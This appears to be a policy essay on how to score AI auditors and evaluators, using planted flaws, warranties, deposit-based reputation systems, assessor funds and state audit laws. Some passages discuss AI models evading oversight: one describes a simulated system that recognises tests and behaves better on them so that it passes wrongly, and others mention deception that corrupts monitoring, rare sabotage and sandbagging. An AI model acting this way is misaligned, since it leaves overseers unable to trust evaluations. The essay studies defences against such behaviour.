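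Connecticut's limit of five verifiers could help or hurt established evaluators, depending on how officials choose the five. Choosing by reputation would give well-known evaluators an official endorsement without scoring them. If officials used a competitive test instead, an evaluator that refused to take it could lose its place to a rival for the length of the pilot.

Refundable payments would be uncomfortable for an incumbent that suspected it was missing flaws, because each discovered miss would cost it money. If the government published the refunds, they would become a partial track record.

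Insurers would probably put the most pressure on incumbents to take a test, but they might keep the results private because a rival insurer could use a published ranking without paying for the tests, just as some investors free-ride on others who pay for credit ratings. If they did, an incumbent could do badly and lose its insurance clients but keep its reputation with everyone else.

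## Proposals to score AI auditors

The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers based on their plans, and an insurer might keep its test results private. Other proposals would assess the quality of AI auditors more directly. Most would judge them by how much access they had, whether other auditors agree with them, or whether they followed a standard. Only a few would show how often an auditor misses a flaw.

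### Four levels of audit

Anyone relying on an audit needs to know how thorough it was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much access the auditor has and how much it must take on the company's word. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What the audit could detect | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out of a model, and anything the company hides |
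| 2: moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Carelessness, and test results that the company picked because they looked good | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the auditor's own monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new ways of evading detection |

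Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought levels 3 and 4 might become possible in 2027 if investment began quickly.

These levels describe an audit without measuring the auditor's skill. Alder and Birch, the imaginary evaluators that found nine and two of the ten flaws, respectively, could both sell a level 1 audit, and the label would make them look equally good. The levels would still help with scoring, because an organiser could use them to limit comparisons to auditors that had the same access and time.

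### Agreement rates and repeat audits

Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public analysis of audit quality, published at least quarterly. The analysts would check whether audit reports contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the work, whether they meet the AEF-1 standard, and how often auditors agree. AVERI, the think tank behind the proposal, might be able to do this analysis itself. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it is not trying to become an auditor, although it does plan some pilot audits.

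Agreement rates can mislead because auditors can agree by chance. If two auditors each flagged a random 10% of models without examining any, they would still agree on 82% of them, because both would clear most models. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa, which is 0 when auditors agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

Auditors who agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, can still all be wrong. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that at least three different AI models judge each AI agent, and that their kappa stay between 0.4 and 0.95. If a judge agrees too closely with the others, the system replaces it. This rule would penalise human auditors for all spotting an obvious flaw, but near-perfect agreement on hard cases would be a good reason to check whether they share a blind spot.

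Repeating an audit (re-performance) is better at exposing carelessness and unsupported conclusions. Suppose the first auditor misses 30 of 100 flaws. A second auditor that also detects 70% of flaws, but makes unrelated mistakes, would find 21 of those 30. One that used identical methods might find none, so the organiser should choose a second auditor that works differently.

Repeating a random fifth of audits would add about a fifth to the total cost, or $60,000 to $120,000 per level 1 audit and at least $200,000 per level 2 audit. Level 4 already includes similar repetition, since several teams with no shared dependencies would have to verify the company independently.

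### A body that audits the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit oversight body for AI auditors, modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, inspect auditors' work, fine auditors for serious violations and withdraw their credentials if necessary. To stop one government from controlling it, several governments could appoint and remove board members. Many members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

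An accrediting body would find it hard to withdraw credentials while the field is small. If it removed one of four accredited auditors, the other three would each have to take on a third more work. Developers and governments that needed audits would probably press the body to be lenient.

Like the PCAOB, the body might also end up measuring how well auditors support their conclusions rather than how often they are wrong. Brundage and colleagues ask for quality indicators that are hard to game, but leave the choice to future research. Obvious candidates are the share of planted flaws an auditor detects and its rate of false alarms. The body would first have to decide which flaws matter, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that there is little agreement about the key risks.

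### Evaluators that pay for what they miss

An evaluator could instead offer a kind of warranty, paying out if it missed a serious flaw. But the payout has to be very large if missed flaws are rarely discovered.

Suppose one in ten models has a serious flaw, and one in twenty missed flaws is ever discovered. Careful work raises an evaluator's detection rate from 50% to 90% and costs an extra $100,000 per audit. Careful work then lowers the chance of having to pay out by 0.2 percentage points (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.05), so the payout must exceed $50 million before it is worth the money.

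Planted flaws would make the payout affordable. Suppose every audit included a second model that had a planted flaw half the time. Careful work on both models might cost an extra $200,000, but it would cut the chance of missing a planted flaw from 25% to 5%. A payout of just over $1 million would then be enough. That is still a lot for a level 1 audit, but an evaluator could put down a deposit or buy insurance to cover it.

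The payout shouldn't go to the developer. If a developer lost $20 million from a flaw and received a $50 million payout, it would profit from hiding the flaw from its own evaluator. False alarms would need a penalty too, or evaluators would flag every model.

Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's pay should not depend on the result of the audit. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposed checklist for audit reports, would make auditors disclose any performance-based pay that might bias them. Paying for accuracy is compatible with both if pay depends on whether the verdict was right, not on which verdict the auditor gave. A verdict is easy to check when the flaw was planted. With a real model, lawyers could argue for years about whether a flaw was serious and whether the auditor should have found it. Brundage and colleagues also worry that auditors facing heavy liability would turn down the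 riskiest systems, which need audits most.

### Deposits and reputation scores

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed version of this idea from a neighbouring field. Its system, SIGIL, vets "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools that people add to AI agents. At least five auditors put down deposits and vote on whether a skill is safe, and those with better reputations get more votes. Auditors who vote with the majority earn a reward, and those in the minority lose twice the standard reward.

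If an approved skill later turns out to be malicious, the auditors who approved it lose money and 30 reputation points. Auditors who voted against it share 40% of that money and gain reputation. If the skill causes no trouble during a monitoring period, the auditors who approved it gain 15 points.

An honest dissenter loses money at first and is compensated only if the malicious skill is later exposed. Suppose the standard reward is $100, and one of five equally respected auditors correctly rejects a malicious skill. The dissenter immediately loses $200. If someone later exposes the skill, the other four lose $200 each and the dissenter receives $320, so the dissenter makes money on average only if the chance of exposure is above 62.5%. If two auditors dissent, each receives $120 after exposure and still ends up $80 poorer. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect the gain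 in reputation to make up for part of the loss.

SIGIL also puts newcomers at a disadvantage. They start with 100 reputation points out of a possible 1,000 and earn a tenth of the full reward, but they lose as much as anyone else when they vote with the minority. A newcomer has to vote with the majority about 95% of the time to break even, compared with 67% for an auditor with the highest reputation. These terms stop attackers from flooding the system with fake auditors. AI evaluators like METR could not be faked in large numbers, so a similar scheme for them could treat newcomers more generously.

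PeerBench has the same weakness in a stronger form. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) designed it in *Benchmarking is Broken* to improve the tests used to compare AI models. Reviewers rate the quality of each test, and a reviewer's reputation is the correlation between their ratings and the final consensus. Those who keep deviating from the consensus can lose their deposits. Reviewers can also see earlier ratings, so copying them is the safest way to protect a reputation. The organiser of a contest for AI evaluators could avoid this by keeping verdicts secret until all were submitted, and scoring them against planted flaws instead of the majority view.

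### Scoring evaluators on a system's real work

Known answers can come from the work an AI system does for its users, as well as from planted flaws. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes checking an evaluator's estimate against that work. Before the work begins, an independent checker secretly picks a random sample of future tasks and publishes a coded commitment to that choice, which hides the sample but prevents anyone from changing it later. After the system has done the sampled tasks, the checker finds out how many it failed.

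A Brier-type rule can then score the evaluator on the same sample. If the system fails 6% of its tasks, an evaluator that had estimated 6% would score better than one that had estimated 2% in about 95% of 400-task samples.

This method also deals with models that behave better when they detect a test. In one of deVadoss's simulations, the system failed 6% of real tasks, above the 5% limit. When it recognised all the tests and made 60% fewer mistakes on them, it wrongly passed 74% of the time. When it was judged on a secret sample of real tasks instead, it passed 0.2% of the time.

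But a random sample usually misses rare failures. deVadoss simulated a system that failed 15% of the time on one kind of task, which made up 1% of its work, and 2% of the time on everything else. With a sample of 400 tasks, the system passed about 85% of the time. A model that attempts sabotage once in a million tasks would almost certainly pass. The method therefore suits evaluators that estimate everyday error rates, such as an insurance agent's, much better than evaluators that look for catastrophic risks. All the results come from simulations, and the method fails if the developer controls the checking.

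### A fund that chooses the assessor

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to rotate between companies after a set period. If each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, the largest companies would each pay about $10 million to $50 million. At Brundage and colleagues' prices, $10 million would pay for at least 16 level 1 audits.

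The fund would remove much of evaluators' incentive to please developers, just as central pay reduced Gujarat pollution auditors' incentive to please the plants they audited. But Koivula and Tlaie would require assessors to have a demonstrated track record in red-teaming. For now, a track record could mean little more than experience, which would favour the evaluators that developers already hire. The fund could instead let new evaluators qualify with a good score on a planted-flaw test.

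### Three evaluators and one fund

Suppose such a fund tests three evaluators before it awards contracts. Maple is an established evaluator that flags a model only when it is sure. Oak is less cautious, and Pine is a newcomer that flags anything suspicious. All three get the same access and time to examine the same 40 models, of which 20 have planted flaws and 20 are sound.

The fund adds up penalty points for misses and false alarms, so the lowest total is best. The table also includes an evaluator that does no work and flags everything.

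| | Flaws missed (of 20) | Sound models flagged (of 20) | Penalty if both errors cost 1 | Penalty if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple | 4 | 0 | 4 | 40 |
| Oak | 2 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Pine | 1 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Flags everything | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Maple ranks first and Pine last of the three when misses and false alarms count equally, but the order reverses when a miss counts ten times as much. Worse, the evaluator that flags everything then beats both Maple and Oak.

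This happens because half the models in the test have a serious flaw. If only one in ten models in ordinary work has such a flaw, 100 of them would include ten flawed models and 90 sound ones. At the same error rates, Maple would miss two flaws and raise no false alarms, for a penalty of 20. Oak would score 28, Pine 45.5 and the evaluator that flags everything 90. Maple would be best even though a miss carries ten times the penalty of a false alarm. Oak takes the lead only when a miss carries more than 18 times the penalty, and Pine when it carries more than 45 times. The fund needs plenty of flawed models to measure detection rates, but it should adjust the penalties to match how common flaws are in ordinary work.

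Suppose the fund awards 60 contracts a year, worth $500,000 each. It divides 30 equally among the three evaluators that qualify and awards the other 30 by score: 15 to the best, 10 to the next and five to the last. Using the unadjusted scores, Maple gets 25 contracts if both errors are penalized equally, but 15 if a miss is penalized ten times as heavily. Pine gets 15 in the first case and 25 in the second. The choice of penalty therefore moves $5 million a year from one to the other with no change in how well either performs.

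Chance can also decide the winner. If Pine had missed two flaws instead of one, its score in the last column would have been 29, and Oak would have won. The fund shouldn't move five contracts because of one flaw. It could combine several years' results, or give equal shares to evaluators whose scores are too close to separate.

### How an established evaluator might respond

Maple might refuse to take the test. If the fund gives unscored evaluators nothing from the second group of contracts, Maple gets ten contracts by refusing and at least 15 by taking part, even if it comes last. It would still refuse if it expected to lose more than five contracts from other clients because of a bad public score. The fund could reduce that risk by publishing broad bands instead of exact scores. It could also award more contracts by score, so that Maple would give up more by refusing.

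Maple might also take the test and lobby over the penalties. It would argue that false alarms delay useful products, while Pine would argue that a missed flaw could be catastrophic. Both arguments would be reasonable, but both auditors would also have $5 million at stake. The fund should therefore choose the penalties before anyone takes the test. It should also publish both error rates so that buyers can apply their own penalties. For example, an insurer that expected to lose $60 million from a missed flaw and $1 million from a false alarm would prefer Pine.

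Incumbents may prefer checks other than scoring. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of assessors' work, but not for published error rates. Schellman would have an advantage if buyers insisted on accreditation. Still, the proposal isn't evidence that Desai wants to avoid scoring, and an independent review could include repeating some of Schellman's audits.

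All three evaluators would also train for the test. To counter this, PeerBench proposes keeping new questions secret, retiring them after use and then publishing them for practice. A fund could do the same with flawed models, and the 56 models from Sheshadri and colleagues would make a good first practice set. To keep evaluators careful after the test, the fund could occasionally give them a model with a planted flaw under an ordinary contract, without warning.

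### Fair objections from evaluators

Evaluators could reasonably worry that a contest would leak their methods. SIGIL requires each auditor to post a separate deposit, which it forfeits along with all its reputation if someone proves that it leaked a confidential skill. A contest organiser could offer evaluators the same guarantee. But leaks are hard to trace, so it would be safer for the organiser to collect only verdicts and enough evidence to show that the correct ones weren't guesses.

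Another objection is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people treat it as a target. Evaluators might look only for the kinds of flaw that organisers tend to plant. Brundage and colleagues add that standards often take years to update, while AI can change within months. The fund therefore has a reason to award only half its contracts by score and let the other half pay for open-ended investigations that no test would reward.

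Scoring could also discourage auditors from sharing what they learn, as cash prizes can discourage forecasters. If Oak invents a better way to detect deception, publishing it might help Pine win five of Oak's contracts. The fund could pay Oak for publishing the method, or give Oak part of the credit when a rival uses it to find a planted flaw.

Small entrants could also struggle to spare the staff time. At the pace of the sandbagging game, the test would take about 2% of a year's work for an evaluator with 35 staff and 15% for one with five. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that AI auditing is already concentrated in well-resourced places. The fund could pay for the time that entrants spend on the test, but a good score won't help an entrant if no developer gives it access. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues suggest in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*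 that government institutes could negotiate access for outside evaluators.

### Who could make evaluators take part

A voluntary test would be the quickest to start, and it would show whether planted-flaw scores are reliable before much money depended on them. But established evaluators could ignore the test as long as developers did, and no current commitment would prevent that. On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord that calls on AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai points out that it doesn't define who qualifies.

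Insurers and governments that buy AI systems could add to the pressure a common fund puts on established evaluators by accepting reports only from evaluators that have been scored. An evaluator could still refuse, but it would lose those customers. This works only if the buyers want accuracy and provide enough of the evaluator's income to influence its decision. They should also share one test, because a small evaluator can't take a different version for each buyer.

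Evaluators would find it hardest to refuse scoring if the law required it, and some states already have laws that could include such a requirement. SB 813 failed in California, but StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the state has new laws creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors. The registry would be a natural place to publish scores.

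But a law can require more audits than qualified auditors can do. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the state's new audit law as depending on a profession that doesn't exist. Suppose six developers each need an audit every year, and four auditors apply for approval, each able to do two audits a year. If only one passes a demanding test, four developers can't get an audit, and the state will have to excuse them or lower the pass mark. It would be safer to start by requiring auditors to take the test and publish their scores, then set a pass mark once regulators know what a good auditor can achieve.
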